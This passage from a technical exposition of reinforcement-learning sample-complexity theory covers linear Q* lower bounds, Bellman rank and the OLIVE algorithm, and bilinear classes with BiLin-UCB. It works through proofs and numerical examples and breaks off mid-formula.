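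Linear Q* is also enough if the learner has both a simulator and a constant gap, a result that Wang and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang. To see why both matter, suppose the learner works backwards from step H and fits θ* by least squares at each step, using simulator samples from about d well-chosen states and actions. If each sample average is accurate to β, the fitted values at step H are accurate to β√(2d) everywhere. At step H − 1 the learner uses these fitted values to estimate future value, and the new fit amplifies their error. Weisz and colleagues show that the bound on the error grows by a factor of 2 + √(2d) per step. With d = 50, this factor is 12, which compounds to about 6 × 10¹⁰ over ten steps. Their upper bound for this method accordingly grows like (2d)^{H+1}.

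A gap prevents this amplification of errors. Once the error at step H is less than half the gap, the greedy action at that step is optimal in every state. The learner can then follow it to collect unbiased samples of Q* for step H − 1, and no error carries over. But a learner that can only run episodes cannot choose the states it samples, and in the example of Wang and colleagues it almost never reaches the informative ones.

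| Result for linear Q* | Access | Number of actions | What is random | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisz and colleagues, 2020 | simulator | exponential in d | rewards at the last step | of order 2^{−H} at the last step | min(e^{Ω(d)}, Ω(2^H)) |
| Wang and colleagues | episodes | exponential in d | start and transitions | at least 1/24 | 2^{Ω(min(d, H))} |
| Weisz and colleagues, 2021 | simulator | about min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2}) | rewards | not assumed | 2^{Ω(min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2}))} |
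| Wen and Van Roy | episodes | any | nothing | not needed | at most d suboptimal choices |
| Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang | simulator | any | rewards and transitions | constant | polynomial |

### What a positive theorem has to add

The amplification of errors suggests one kind of extra assumption, linking the class to the dynamics. The least-squares fit at step H − 1 goes wrong because its target, the reward plus the greedy value of an imperfect f at the next state, need not be linear in the features, even though Q* is. If the Bellman operator mapped every linear function to a linear function, the target would always lie in the class. Bellman completeness is the general form of this assumption, and it is much stronger than realizability, which concerns only Q*.

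The other kind of assumption links the states that different policies visit. In the tree, evidence against one hypothesis gives the learner almost no information about the rest, because their policies lead to different states. The original lower bound of Krishnamurthy and colleagues uses a process with only 2H hidden states, which the learner does not observe directly, and Q* depends on the whole history of the episode. If Q* instead depends only on the current observation and transitions are deterministic, their algorithm needs on the order of MA²H⁶ ln|F|/ε³ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step. There may be infinitely many observations, but all policies pass through the same few hidden states, so what the learner finds out on one path also applies to others.

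Wang and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound from episodes alone by assuming linear Q*, a gap, and a constant C such that, for every policy and step, the average squared loss over the states the policy visits is at most C times the square of its average loss. The last condition prevents a policy from having a small average loss only because its large losses occur in states it rarely visits. In their hard example, some policies violate this condition unless C is exponentially large.

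## What is Bellman rank, and how does a low rank give a guarantee?

In the tree, a learner that tests one path learns almost nothing about the others. Jiang and colleagues introduced the Bellman rank to measure how far evidence from one policy applies to others. If the rank is small, the errors that hypotheses make under a few roll-in policies determine their errors under all the rest.

### The Bellman error matrix

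At each step h, the average Bellman errors form a matrix with one row for each roll-in policy and one column for each hypothesis, as in Jamieson's *Lecture 15*. The roll-in policies are the greedy policies of the hypotheses in F, so the matrix is |F| × |F|. The entry in row f′ and column f is 𝓔(f, π_{f′}, h), the average error of f over the states that π_{f′} reaches. With a million hypotheses, the matrix has 10¹² entries at each of the H steps.

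The column for Q* contains only zeros. The diagonal entries for f are its Bellman errors on the states its greedy policy reaches, and the telescoping identity sums these errors.

In the two-step example, let F contain Q* and the three faulty functions: f, which overrates going right in y; g, which underrates x; and k, which assigns 0.9 to both actions in y (suppose that k's tie goes to left). At step 2 the matrix is:

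| Roll-in policy | State reached | Q* | f | g | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy for Q* | x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| greedy for f | y | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| greedy for g | y | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| greedy for k | x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

There are four rows but only two different ones, so the rank is 2. A policy that goes left nine times in ten would add the row 0, 0.08, −0.45, 0.06, which is 0.9 times the x row plus 0.1 times the y row, so the rank would still be 2.

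A problem has Bellman rank at most d if, for every step h, there are vectors Xₕ(f′) and Wₕ(f) with d entries each such that

𝓔(f, π_{f′}, h) = ⟨Xₕ(f′), Wₕ(f)⟩ for all f and f′ in F.

The first vector depends only on the roll-in policy and the second only on the hypothesis. The definition also requires the product of their lengths to be at most some finite number ζ. The vectors appear only in the analysis, so the learner does not need to know them. In the example, X₂(f′) lists the probabilities of reaching x and y, and W₂(f) lists the errors that f makes there, so W₂(f) = (0, 0.8) and W₂(g) = (−0.5, 0).

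### Which problems have a low rank

The same construction works for every tabular process. Let Xₕ(f′) list the probability that π_{f′} is in each state at step h, and let Wₕ(f) list the error of f in each state when π_f chooses the action. Their inner product is the average Bellman error, so the rank is at most the number of states S for any class F. The probabilities add up to 1 and each error is at most 2 in absolute value, which gives ζ = 2√S.

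This bound is useless for the tree, which has A^{H−1} states at step H. The rank is actually that large. Each of these states has at least one leaf below it that is not the better one. The function for such a leaf has an error of ε in the state above it and zero in all other states, except possibly the state above the better leaf. Choosing one such leaf per state therefore gives A^{H−1} functions whose columns are linearly independent. With two actions and 80 steps, the rank is about 6 × 10²³.

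A process can have many states and still have a low rank. Suppose each transition first draws one of d hidden values, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action, and then draws the next state from a distribution that depends only on the hidden value. Every policy then produces a mixture of the same d distributions over states. Xₕ(f′) lists the weights of the mixture and Wₕ(f) lists the average error of f under each of the d distributions, so the rank is at most d. The learner does not need to know the hidden values. Jiang and colleagues prove this bound for transition matrices that are a product of two such probability tables. Before their paper, no algorithm with a polynomial guarantee was known for this case.

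The argument also covers partially observed processes, in which the learner sees only an observation generated at random from the hidden state. Jiang and colleagues have in mind experiments in which an agent moves through a small grid but receives raw images. The number of possible images is enormous, but the rank is at most the number of hidden states if the functions in F are reactive, meaning that they depend only on the current observation. This is because, given the hidden state at step h, the earlier actions do not affect the observation, the reward or the next observation. A grid with 100 cells therefore has rank at most 100. The earlier algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues for this setting needed deterministic transitions, and Jiang and colleagues remove that condition. The restriction to reactive functions is essential. The result does not cover the hard process with 2H hidden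 states, because its Q* depends on the whole history.

Linear-quadratic control has a low rank for a different reason. The state is a vector x of n real numbers, the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. If F contains linear policies and quadratic value functions, the Bellman error of a hypothesis is a quadratic function of x. Its average depends on the roll-in policy only through the averages of the n² products xᵢxⱼ. With the constant term, this gives a rank of at most n² + 1, or 101 for ten state variables. However, Jiang and colleagues' algorithm does not apply directly, because it needs a finite number of actions.

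### The algorithm OLIVE

OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination) starts with all of F and repeats five steps.

1. Optimistic choice: among the surviving hypotheses, select the one that predicts the highest value at the start, and call it f_t in round t. (If the starting state is random, OLIVE first estimates each prediction from a sample of starting states.)
2. Test run: play π_{f_t} for some number of episodes, of order H²/ε² up to logarithmic factors, and estimate the average Bellman error of f_t on its own states at every step, to within ε/(8H).
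3. Stopping rule: if the H estimates add up to at most 5ε/8, return π_{f_t}.
4. Choice of step: otherwise, pick a step h_t at which the estimate is at least 5ε/(8H). There must be one, since the sum exceeds 5ε/8.
5. Elimination: play a new batch of episodes in which π_{f_t} chooses every action except the one at step h_t, which is uniformly random. Use this batch to estimate 𝓔(f, π_{f_t}, h_t) for every surviving f, discard each f whose estimate is larger in size than φ = ε/(12H√d), and go back to the first step.

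OLIVE takes a random action at step h_t because the average Bellman error of f depends on the action π_f would take there, and different hypotheses take different actions. For each f, OLIVE counts only the episodes in which the random action agrees with π_f, and gives each of them a weight of A. The method of Kearns, Mansour and Ng does the same at all H steps, which introduces a factor of A^H, while OLIVE does it at only one step per episode. The action at the next step does not have to match, because f's greedy value there can be calculated from the observed state.

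When OLIVE stops, the true errors of f_t add up to at most 5ε/8 + H × ε/(8H) = 3ε/4. By optimism, the loss is also at most 3ε/4. The remaining ε/4 allows for errors in the predictions when the starting state is random.

In the example, with accurate estimates and a small ε, OLIVE first selects f, which predicts 0.9. The test run finds an error of 0.8 at step 2. The elimination batch comes from state y and removes both f and k, whose errors there are 0.8 and 0.6. Of the two remaining hypotheses, Q* predicts 0.6 and g predicts 0.3, so OLIVE selects Q*, finds no error and stops. It discards k without running k's policy, which is optimal. It never detects g's error in x and does not need to, because g never has the highest prediction.

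### Why OLIVE stops: the argument without noise

Suppose that all estimates are exact, and set ε and φ to zero. Look only at the rounds in which OLIVE eliminates at one particular step h. After each such round i, every surviving hypothesis f satisfies

⟨Xₕ(f_i), Wₕ(f)⟩ = 0,

because OLIVE has discarded all the others. Now suppose that in a later round t it selects f_t and again finds an error at step h, so that ⟨Xₕ(f_t), Wₕ(f_t)⟩ is not zero. If Xₕ(f_t) were a linear combination of the earlier vectors Xₕ(f_i), then ⟨Xₕ(f_t), Wₕ(f_t)⟩ would be the same combination of the numbers ⟨Xₕ(f_i), Wₕ(f_t)⟩. These are all zero, since f_t survived the earlier rounds. This is a contradiction, so Xₕ(f_t) is linearly independent of the earlier vectors.

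At most d vectors in a d-dimensional space can be linearly independent. OLIVE therefore eliminates at most d times at each step and dH times in all, so it returns a policy by round dH + 1 at the latest. This bound on the number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of F or the number of states.

Optimism matters because an elimination round makes progress only if the selected hypothesis has an error on the states its own policy visits. Without optimism, a learner could keep selecting hypotheses that, like g, correctly predict a poor reward, and never gain a new constraint.

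### The volume argument with noise

Linear independence is too weak a condition when there is sampling noise, because two vectors can be independent but differ so little that a small estimation error hides the difference. The proof for the noisy case therefore needs each new vector to differ from the earlier ones by a definite margin.

If each estimate in the elimination step is accurate to φ, then Q* always survives, and every other survivor has a true error of at most 2φ under the earlier roll-in policies. But the next hypothesis to trigger an elimination has a true error of at least ε/(2H) under its own roll-in policy, which is 3√d times 2φ.

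Think of the vectors Wₕ(f) of the survivors as points in d-dimensional space. At first they lie somewhere in a ball. Each elimination at step h keeps only the points in a slab, the region between two parallel planes on either side of the origin. Jiang and colleagues draw the smallest ellipsoid around the region that remains and follow its volume. Since the region stretches at least 3√d times as far as the edge of the new slab, the cut removes a large part of it, and they show that the volume of the ellipsoid falls to at most 3/5 of what it was. It cannot fall for ever, because a small ball around the origin lies inside every slab. Comparing the volumes of the first ball and the last gives at most

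d ln(ζ/(2φ)) / ln(5/3)

eliminations at each step. For d = 10, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 2√d, this is about 184, compared with 10 in the noiseless case.

The factor √d in the threshold comes from the geometry of the ball. If a slab through the centre of a unit ball extends 1/√d or more to each side, the smallest ellipsoid containing the part of the ball inside the slab is the ball itself, so the cut does not reduce the ellipsoid's volume. The slab has to be thinner, which requires correspondingly more accurate estimates.

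### The theorem

Suppose that F is realizable, that the Bellman rank is at most d and that the total reward of an episode is at most 1. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OLIVE returns a policy within ε of optimal after a number of episodes of order

d²H³A ln(|F|ζ/δ) / ε²,

up to further logarithmic factors. There are about dH rounds. In each, the elimination batch has to be accurate to φ for all hypotheses at once, which takes about A ln|F|/φ² episodes, or dH²A ln|F|/ε². One factor of d thus comes from the number of rounds and the other from the accuracy that the volume argument demands.

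If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, as in Du and colleagues, the bound becomes d²H⁵A ln|F|/ε², because the change of scale replaces ε by ε/H. The algorithm and the proof stay the same.

The learner doesn't need to know d in advance. It can run OLIVE with the guesses 2, 4, 8 and so on, and abandon a run that exceeds the number of rounds allowed for its guess. A guess that is too small may waste episodes, but it cannot produce a bad policy, because the accuracy of the estimates still matches the threshold and Q* is not eliminated. The total number of episodes rises only by logarithmic factors. For infinite classes, measures of dimension replace ln|F|, and the proof gives A² instead of A. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the extra factor of A is a weakness of the proof. They also extend the theorem to classes and ranks that satisfy the assumptions only approximately. OLIVE's main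 drawback is the computation it needs to go through every hypothesis in F.

The next table compares the bound with two methods that need no assumption about rank. Taking random actions needs about A^H ln|F|/ε² episodes, and running the greedy policy of every hypothesis in turn needs about |F| ln|F|/ε². The table uses d = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, and leaves out constants and all logarithms except ln|F|.

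| Method | H = 10, \|F\| = 10⁶ | H = 20, \|F\| = 10⁶ | H = 20, \|F\| = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | 6 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁹ | 9 × 10⁹ |
| Random actions | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Every hypothesis in turn | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Doubling the horizon multiplies OLIVE's figure by 8 and the figure for random actions by about a million. At 20 steps, however, trying each of a million hypotheses takes fewer samples than OLIVE's bound. The theorem is useful when both A^H and |F| are too large for brute force, as in the last column. Even a class of 10¹² functions is small, since forty parameters with two possible values each give about that many.

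The constants in the proof are also large. With δ = 0.05 and ζ = 2√d, the sample sizes in the theorem come to about 9 × 10¹³ episodes for the first column. With constants included in both bounds, OLIVE's guarantee becomes better than the one for random actions at about 18 steps, compared with 10 steps when constants are ignored. In practice, OLIVE might need far fewer episodes than the proof's bound.

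### How close the bound is to optimal

Jiang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dAH/ε² for tabular processes with d states per step. In their construction, the learner starts in a waiting state and at each step moves with probability 1/H to one of d − 3 decision states, chosen at random. In a decision state, one action leads to a final reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is proportional to ε, and the other actions do so with probability 1/2. The process thus contains H(d − 3) separate slot-machine problems. Solving one takes about A/τ² visits, each episode visits at most one, and learning about one doesn't help with the others.

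OLIVE's bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of dH² ln|F|, which is about 14,000 for d = 10, H = 10 and a million hypotheses. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because the lower bound is for tabular processes, the easiest members of the family, and does not account for the difficulty of large state spaces. When d = H = 1, the problem is a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a random situation, takes one action and receives its reward. OLIVE's bound is then A ln|F|/ε², which is already optimal. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) later reduced d² to d with a different algorithm, GOLF, but GOLF needs Bellman completeness as an extra assumption.

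### V-type and Q-type rank

The rank defined so far is what Jin and colleagues call the V-type. It tests f with the action that π_f would take at step h. The Q-type rank uses the action of the roll-in policy instead:

𝓔_Q(f, π_{f′}, h) = E[ (fₕ − Tₕ fₕ₊₁)(sₕ, aₕ) ], where π_{f′} chooses all actions up to and including aₕ.

The two errors are equal when f′ = f, so the diagonal of the matrix and the argument from optimism don't change. The errors differ in the off-diagonal entries, which are used to test the other hypotheses.

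The factor A in the theorem comes from this difference. In the V-type test, only one episode in A is informative about a given hypothesis, so by the same variance argument as for random actions, the number of episodes grows in proportion to A. The Q-type test evaluates every hypothesis on the same actions, those that π_{f′} took, so every episode is informative about every hypothesis. Jin and colleagues show that this version of OLIVE needs about d²H³ ln|F|/ε² episodes, where d is now the Q-type rank. This bound does not depend on A, so the number of actions may even be infinite.

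The Q-type rank can give a worse bound than the V-type rank. In a tabular process, the Q-type rank can be as large as SA, because the roll-in vector has to list the probability of each state-action pair. The bound then contains S²A², against S²A for the V-type. The difference is larger for low-rank transitions. The d mixture weights describe which states a policy reaches but not which action it takes in each, so the V-type rank is at most d while the Q-type rank may be much higher.

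There are also problems that have a low rank only in the Q-type sense. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Lecture 12*, points out that a rank can be low for two separate reasons. Either the distributions over states lie in a space of few dimensions, as with hidden states, or the Bellman errors themselves are linear functions. The second reason applies when F consists of linear functions fₕ(s, a) = ⟨φₕ(s, a), θₕ⟩ with d features and the Bellman operator maps each of them to another linear function, a condition known as linear Bellman completeness. Write θ̃ₕ for the parameters of Tₕ fₕ₊₁. The Bellman error at a state and action is then ⟨φₕ(s, a), θₕ − θ̃ₕ⟩, and its average under the roll-in policy π_{f′} is

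𝓔_Q(f, π_{f′}, h) = ⟨ E_{π_{f′}}[φₕ(sₕ, aₕ)], θₕ − θ̃ₕ ⟩.

The first vector depends only on the roll-in policy and the second only on f, so the Q-type rank is at most d. With the V-type test, the action is π_f(sₕ), so the average feature vector depends on both the roll-in policy and π_f, and this factorisation no longer works.

Du and colleagues nevertheless mark linear Bellman complete models as outside Bellman rank in their tables comparing frameworks, where Bellman rank has its original V-type definition. They also prove the Q-type factorisation above and use it to place these models in the larger family of bilinear classes, which covers both types of rank.

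## What is a bilinear class, and what does its theorem guarantee?

OLIVE uses the diagonal of the Bellman error matrix to bound the loss of the policy it has just run, and the off-diagonal entries to decide which other hypotheses to discard. The diagonal entries have to be Bellman errors because the telescoping identity is about Bellman errors. The off-diagonal entries can be replaced by any quantity that factorises in the same way, is zero for Q*, and can be estimated for every hypothesis from one batch of data. The bilinear classes of Du and colleagues allow such replacements.

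### The simplest case

In their talk, Du and colleagues start from the linear bandit, a problem with one state and one step. There may be very many actions, but the expected reward of action a is ⟨θ*, φ(a)⟩, where the learner knows the d-dimensional feature vector φ(a) and does not know θ*. A hypothesis θ predicts the reward ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩, and its greedy policy plays the action a_θ with the highest prediction. The prediction for that action is too high by

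⟨θ − θ*, φ(a_θ)⟩.

The learner can estimate this number without knowing θ* by playing a_θ several times and subtracting the average reward from the prediction. It can reuse the same rewards to test every other hypothesis θ′ in the class, because ⟨θ′, φ(a_θ)⟩ minus the average reward estimates ⟨θ′ − θ*, φ(a_θ)⟩.

### The definition

For problems with more than one step, the definition has five parts: a decision process, a hypothesis class F, a vector space, a discrepancy function and an estimation policy. Each hypothesis f has a value function Q_f, and V_f(s) is the maximum of Q_f(s, a) over actions. The discrepancy function ℓ_f(oₕ, g) takes one observed transition, oₕ = (rₕ, sₕ, aₕ, sₕ₊₁), and returns a number that scores hypothesis g. The estimation policy π_est(f) chooses the action at the step under test. It is usually either π_f, which makes estimation on-policy, or a uniformly random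 choice.

These ingredients form a bilinear class if F is realizable, meaning that some member f* gives Q*, and if there are vectors Wₕ(f) and Xₕ(f) that satisfy two conditions at every step h.

1. Bilinear regret: for every f in F, |𝓔(f, π_f, h)| ≤ |⟨Wₕ(f) − Wₕ(f*), Xₕ(f)⟩|.
2. Data reuse: for every f and g in F, |E[ℓ_f(oₕ, g)]| = |⟨Wₕ(g) − Wₕ(f*), Xₕ(f)⟩|, where π_f chooses the actions before step h and π_est(f) chooses the action at step h.

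The bilinear regret condition concerns only f's errors on its own path. Here, "regret" means the gap between the reward f predicts and the reward its policy earns. The data reuse condition concerns every other hypothesis g on the same path. Its inner product is zero when g = f*, so the correct hypothesis always has an average discrepancy of zero.

As with Bellman rank, the vectors Wₕ and Xₕ only have to exist. The learner never computes them, and usually could not, because they depend on transition probabilities it does not know. It needs the discrepancy function, the estimation policy and F. It also needs upper bounds on the vectors' dimension and lengths to set its parameters.

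### Both types of Bellman rank are special cases

For the Q-type rank, the discrepancy is the ordinary one-sample Bellman error of g,

ℓ_f(oₕ, g) = Q_g(sₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − V_g(sₕ₊₁),

and estimation is on-policy. Its average over the path of π_f is an entry of the Q-type matrix, which factorises by assumption, so data reuse holds. The diagonal entry is 𝓔(f, π_f, h), so bilinear regret holds with equality.

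For the V-type rank, the estimation policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and the discrepancy is the reweighted test from OLIVE's elimination batch. It equals A × (V_g(sₕ) − rₕ − V_g(sₕ₊₁)) if aₕ = π_g(sₕ), and 0 otherwise, so its average is the V-type entry.

In both cases the discrepancy depends on g alone, and f matters only through the data.

### Why the discrepancy may depend on f: linear mixture models

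The linear mixture model needs a discrepancy that also depends on f. Du, Kakade and colleagues, in *What Structural Conditions Permit Generalization in Reinforcement Learning?*, motivate the model with a learner that has d simulators. The true transition probabilities are a weighted average of the simulators' probabilities, with unknown weights. In general form,

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨θ*ₕ, φ(s, a, s′)⟩ and expected reward = ⟨θ*ₕ, ψ(s, a)⟩,

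where the learner knows φ and ψ. With simulators, entry i of φ(s, a, s′) is the probability that simulator i assigns to s′. A hypothesis g is a list of weight vectors θ₁, …, θ_H, and Q_g and V_g are the optimal values in the environment that those weights describe.

For any value function V at the next step, define the vector

z_V(s, a) = ψ(s, a) + sum over s′ of φ(s, a, s′) V(s′).

Its inner product with the true weights is the true expectation of rₕ + V(sₕ₊₁), and its inner product with θₕ is the prediction of that expectation under g, which equals Q_g(s, a) when V = V_g.

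The ordinary Bellman error of g, averaged over the path of π_f, is therefore ⟨θₕ − θ*ₕ, E_{π_f}[z_{V_g}(sₕ, aₕ)]⟩. The second vector depends on both f and g, through the policy and through V_g, so this expression does not have the required form. Du and colleagues replace V_g by V_f:

ℓ_f(oₕ, g) = ⟨θₕ, z_{V_f}(sₕ, aₕ)⟩ − rₕ − V_f(sₕ₊₁).

The average is now ⟨θₕ − θ*ₕ, E_{π_f}[z_{V_f}(sₕ, aₕ)]⟩, which gives Wₕ(g) = θₕ and Xₕ(f) = E_{π_f}[z_{V_f}(sₕ, aₕ)]. When g = f, the discrepancy is the ordinary Bellman error, so bilinear regret also holds. This example also shows why the definition subtracts Wₕ(f*), which here equals θ*ₕ and is not zero.

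Suppose there are two simulators and no reward at step h. Simulator 1 always moves to state x and simulator 2 to state y. Let V_f be 0.6 at x and 0.3 at y. If the true weights on the simulators are 0.7 and 0.3, the average of V_f at the next state is 0.51. A hypothesis g with equal weights predicts 0.45, so its average discrepancy is −0.06. The inner product of the weight error (−0.2, 0.2) with (0.6, 0.3) gives the same number. The test checks only whether g predicts the average of V_f correctly, so g can pass even if some of its transition probabilities are wrong.

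### Looser versions of the definition

To cover more models, Du and colleagues define generalised bilinear classes, in which the Bellman error is bounded by an increasing concave function of the inner product instead of by the inner product itself. One example is the kernelized nonlinear regulator, where the next state is U*φ(s, a) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and U* is an unknown matrix. The discrepancy for a candidate U is the squared distance between Uφ(sₕ, aₕ) and the observed next state, minus the expected squared noise. Its average is the mean squared error in predicting the expected next state, which is linear in the entries of (U − U*)ᵀ(U − U*). The Bellman error is at most of order H/σ times the square root of that average.

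The generalised definition also allows the learner to take the largest average discrepancy over a set of test functions. This extends the framework to factored decision processes, in which each component of the state depends on only a few others. Du and colleagues cite a result of Sun and colleagues (2019) that value-based algorithms such as OLIVE can need about 2^H episodes for these processes.

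*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2022) restates the definition of a bilinear class for classes of value functions. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) uses a "hybrid" version. In this version, W also depends on the reward function, and the inner products bound the gap between the predicted and true value of a whole policy.

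### The algorithm BiLin-UCB

BiLin-UCB (UCB stands for upper confidence bound) has three settings: the number of rounds T, the batch size m and a radius R. L̂ᵢₕ(g) is the average of ℓ_{fᵢ}(oₕ, g) over the batch that the learner collected in round i for step h. In round t, BiLin-UCB does the following.

1. Optimistic choice: among all g in F whose sum of L̂ᵢₕ(g)² over the earlier rounds i < t is at most R² at every step h, select the one with the highest V_g(s₀), and call it f_t.
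2. Data collection: for each step h, collect m transitions oₕ, with π_{f_t} choosing the actions before step h and π_est(f_t) choosing the action at step h. On-policy estimation needs m episodes, because each episode provides a transition for every step. Otherwise each step needs its own batch, which makes mH episodes.

After T rounds, BiLin-UCB returns the best of its T policies, which it finds by comparing their average rewards. With on-policy estimation, the batches already contain these rewards. Otherwise, the learner needs comparatively few extra episodes to estimate them.

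In the first step, the learner averages the discrepancies over a batch before it squares them. Because the next state is random, a single discrepancy is usually not zero even for f*. Squaring each one before averaging would add the variance of this noise, which differs between hypotheses. Averaging first removes most of the noise.

OLIVE tests one step per round and permanently discards any hypothesis that fails a single test, whereas BiLin-UCB tests all H steps in every round and limits the sum of squared errors. BiLin-UCB also has no stopping rule, so it always runs for T rounds.

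Suppose F contains Q*, f, g and k from the two-step example, averages are exact, R² = 0.01, and the learner uses the Q-type discrepancy. BiLin-UCB first selects f, which goes right twice. On this path, f has errors of 0 at step 1 and 0.8 at step 2, k has errors of −0.6 and 0.8, and Q* and g have none. From round 2 onwards, only Q* and g satisfy the constraints. BiLin-UCB selects Q* in all these rounds because Q* predicts 0.6, which is higher than g's 0.3.

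### The proof

Du and colleagues assume uniform convergence for the discrepancies, with error ε_gen(m)·conf(δ), where conf(δ) is the factor that depends on δ. The assumption applies because BiLin-UCB collects each batch after choosing f_t, so the batch is a fresh sample from one fixed distribution. A union bound over all TH batches gives accuracy η = ε_gen(m)·conf(δ/(TH)). Let R = √T·η.

f\* satisfies every constraint in every round. Its expected discrepancy is zero for every batch, so each sample average is at most η in absolute value, and the sum of at most T of their squares is at most Tη² = R².

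**The choice is optimistic.** Since f* is always available, the selected f_t predicts at least as much, V_{f_t}(s₀) ≥ V*(s₀). By the telescoping identity and bilinear regret,

V*(s₀) − V^{π_{f_t}}(s₀) ≤ sum over h of |⟨Wₕ(f_t) − Wₕ(f*), Xₕ(f_t)⟩|.

It remains to find a round in which all H terms on the right are small.

**The constraints limit the error in directions already tested.** For a fixed step h, let w_t = Wₕ(f_t) − Wₕ(f*) and x_t = Xₕ(f_t). By data reuse, ⟨w_t, xᵢ⟩ is, up to sign, the expected discrepancy of f_t on the batch from round i. The squares of the sample averages sum to at most Tη², and each average is within η of its expectation. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the sum of ⟨w_t, xᵢ⟩² over i < t is at most 4Tη².

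Now define the matrix M_t = λI + sum over i < t of xᵢxᵢᵀ, for a small number λ > 0. If every Wₕ(f) has length at most B_W, then w_t has length at most 2B_W, and

w_tᵀ M_t w_t ≤ 4λB_W² + 4Tη².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

⟨w_t, x_t⟩² ≤ (4λB_W² + 4Tη²) · u_t, where u_t = x_tᵀ M_t⁻¹ x_t.

The number u_t measures how much the new direction x_t differs from the earlier ones, and it is large only on the first visit to a direction. In one dimension, for example, with every xᵢ = 1 and λ = 0.01, it is 100, 0.99, 0.50 and 0.33 in the first four rounds.

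**The elliptical potential lemma.** This lemma shows that new directions must run out. Adding x_t x_tᵀ to M_t multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + u_t. The product of these factors over T rounds is therefore det(M_T)/det(λI). If every x_t has length at most B_X, the eigenvalues of the sum of the xᵢxᵢᵀ add up to at most TB_X². The determinant is largest when they are all equal, which gives

sum over t of ln(1 + u_t) ≤ d ln(1 + TB_X²/(dλ)).

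The left-hand side has T terms, but the right-hand side grows only like ln T. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* uses the same argument for linear bandits and attributes the original proof to Dani and colleagues (2008). This proof is shorter than the volume argument for OLIVE because it uses a matrix built from the X vectors instead of working with the surviving W vectors.

**At least one round has a small u_t at every step.** Adding the inequality over all H steps multiplies the right-hand side by H. If T is at least this total, the sum of the H logarithms averages at most 1 per round, so it is at most 1 in some round. In that round, u_t ≤ e − 1 at every step. Setting λ = ε_gen(m)²/B_W² and adding the H terms gives a loss of at most 3H(ε_gen(m) + √T·η), since 2√(e − 1) is less than 3.

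The argument does not show which round is good, or that the last policy is better than the earlier ones, so BiLin-UCB has to compare all T policies at the end. The argument also gives no bound on the reward lost while learning. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proves such bounds for bilinear classes of models with a different algorithm, E2D.

### The theorem and a worked example

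Theorem 5.1 of Du and colleagues covers the case where the vectors Xₕ(f) have d dimensions. Choose δ below 1/3 and a batch size m, and run BiLin-UCB for

T = H⌈3d ln(1 + 3B_X²B_W²/ε_gen(m)²)⌉

rounds, where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. With probability at least 1 − δ, it uses at most mHT episodes and returns a hypothesis f with

V*(s₀) − V^{π_f}(s₀) ≤ 3H ε_gen(m) (1 + √T · conf(δ/(TH))).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
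|---|---|---|
| H | number of steps per episode | 5 |
| d | dimension of the vectors Xₕ(f) | 5 |
| B_X, B_W | largest lengths of Xₕ(f) and Wₕ(f) | 1 and 1 |
| m | transitions per batch | depends on F |
| ε_gen(m) | uniform convergence error with m samples | varies below |
| δ | failure probability | 0.05 |
| conf(δ) | effect of δ on that error | √ln(1/δ) |

Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 5. With ε_gen = 0.01, the logarithm in the formula for T is 10.31. Multiplying by 3d = 15 and rounding up gives 155, so T = 5 × 155 = 775. The confidence factor is √ln(775 × 5/0.05) = 3.36, and the bound is 3 × 5 × 0.01 × (1 + 27.8 × 3.36) = 14.2. This is nearly three times the largest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this accuracy. The formula gives a somewhat larger T than the proof needs, but even with the 336 rounds that are enough here, the bound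 would be 9.0.

The next table uses smaller values of ε_gen. The last two columns assume 1,000 hypotheses, discrepancies of at most H + 1 and on-policy estimation. Under these assumptions, Du and colleagues' proof gives ε_gen(m) = 2√2·H·√((1 + ln|F|)/m).

| ε_gen | T | Bound on the loss | Batch size m | Episodes, mT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 775 | 14.2 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.003 | 955 | 4.8 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
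| 0.001 | 1,120 | 1.7 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| 0.0003 | 1,300 | 0.56 | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| 0.000265 | 1,320 | 0.50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.0 × 10¹³ |

The bound falls to 0.5, a tenth of the largest possible return, when the supervised error ε_gen is about 2.65 × 10⁻⁴. The bound is then about 1,900 times ε_gen. T grows slowly as ε_gen shrinks because it depends on ε_gen only through a logarithm, so nearly all of the extra samples come from larger batches.

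The guarantee is of no practical use for a class this small, because running each of the 1,000 greedy policies separately would reach the same accuracy and confidence with about 2.1 million episodes. BiLin-UCB's bound is smaller only when F has more than about 17 billion members.

### Finite classes

For a finite class with discrepancies of at most H + 1, Du and colleagues choose m so that the bound equals the allowed loss ε. The total number of episodes is then of order

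d²H⁷ ln|F| ln(1/δ) / ε²,

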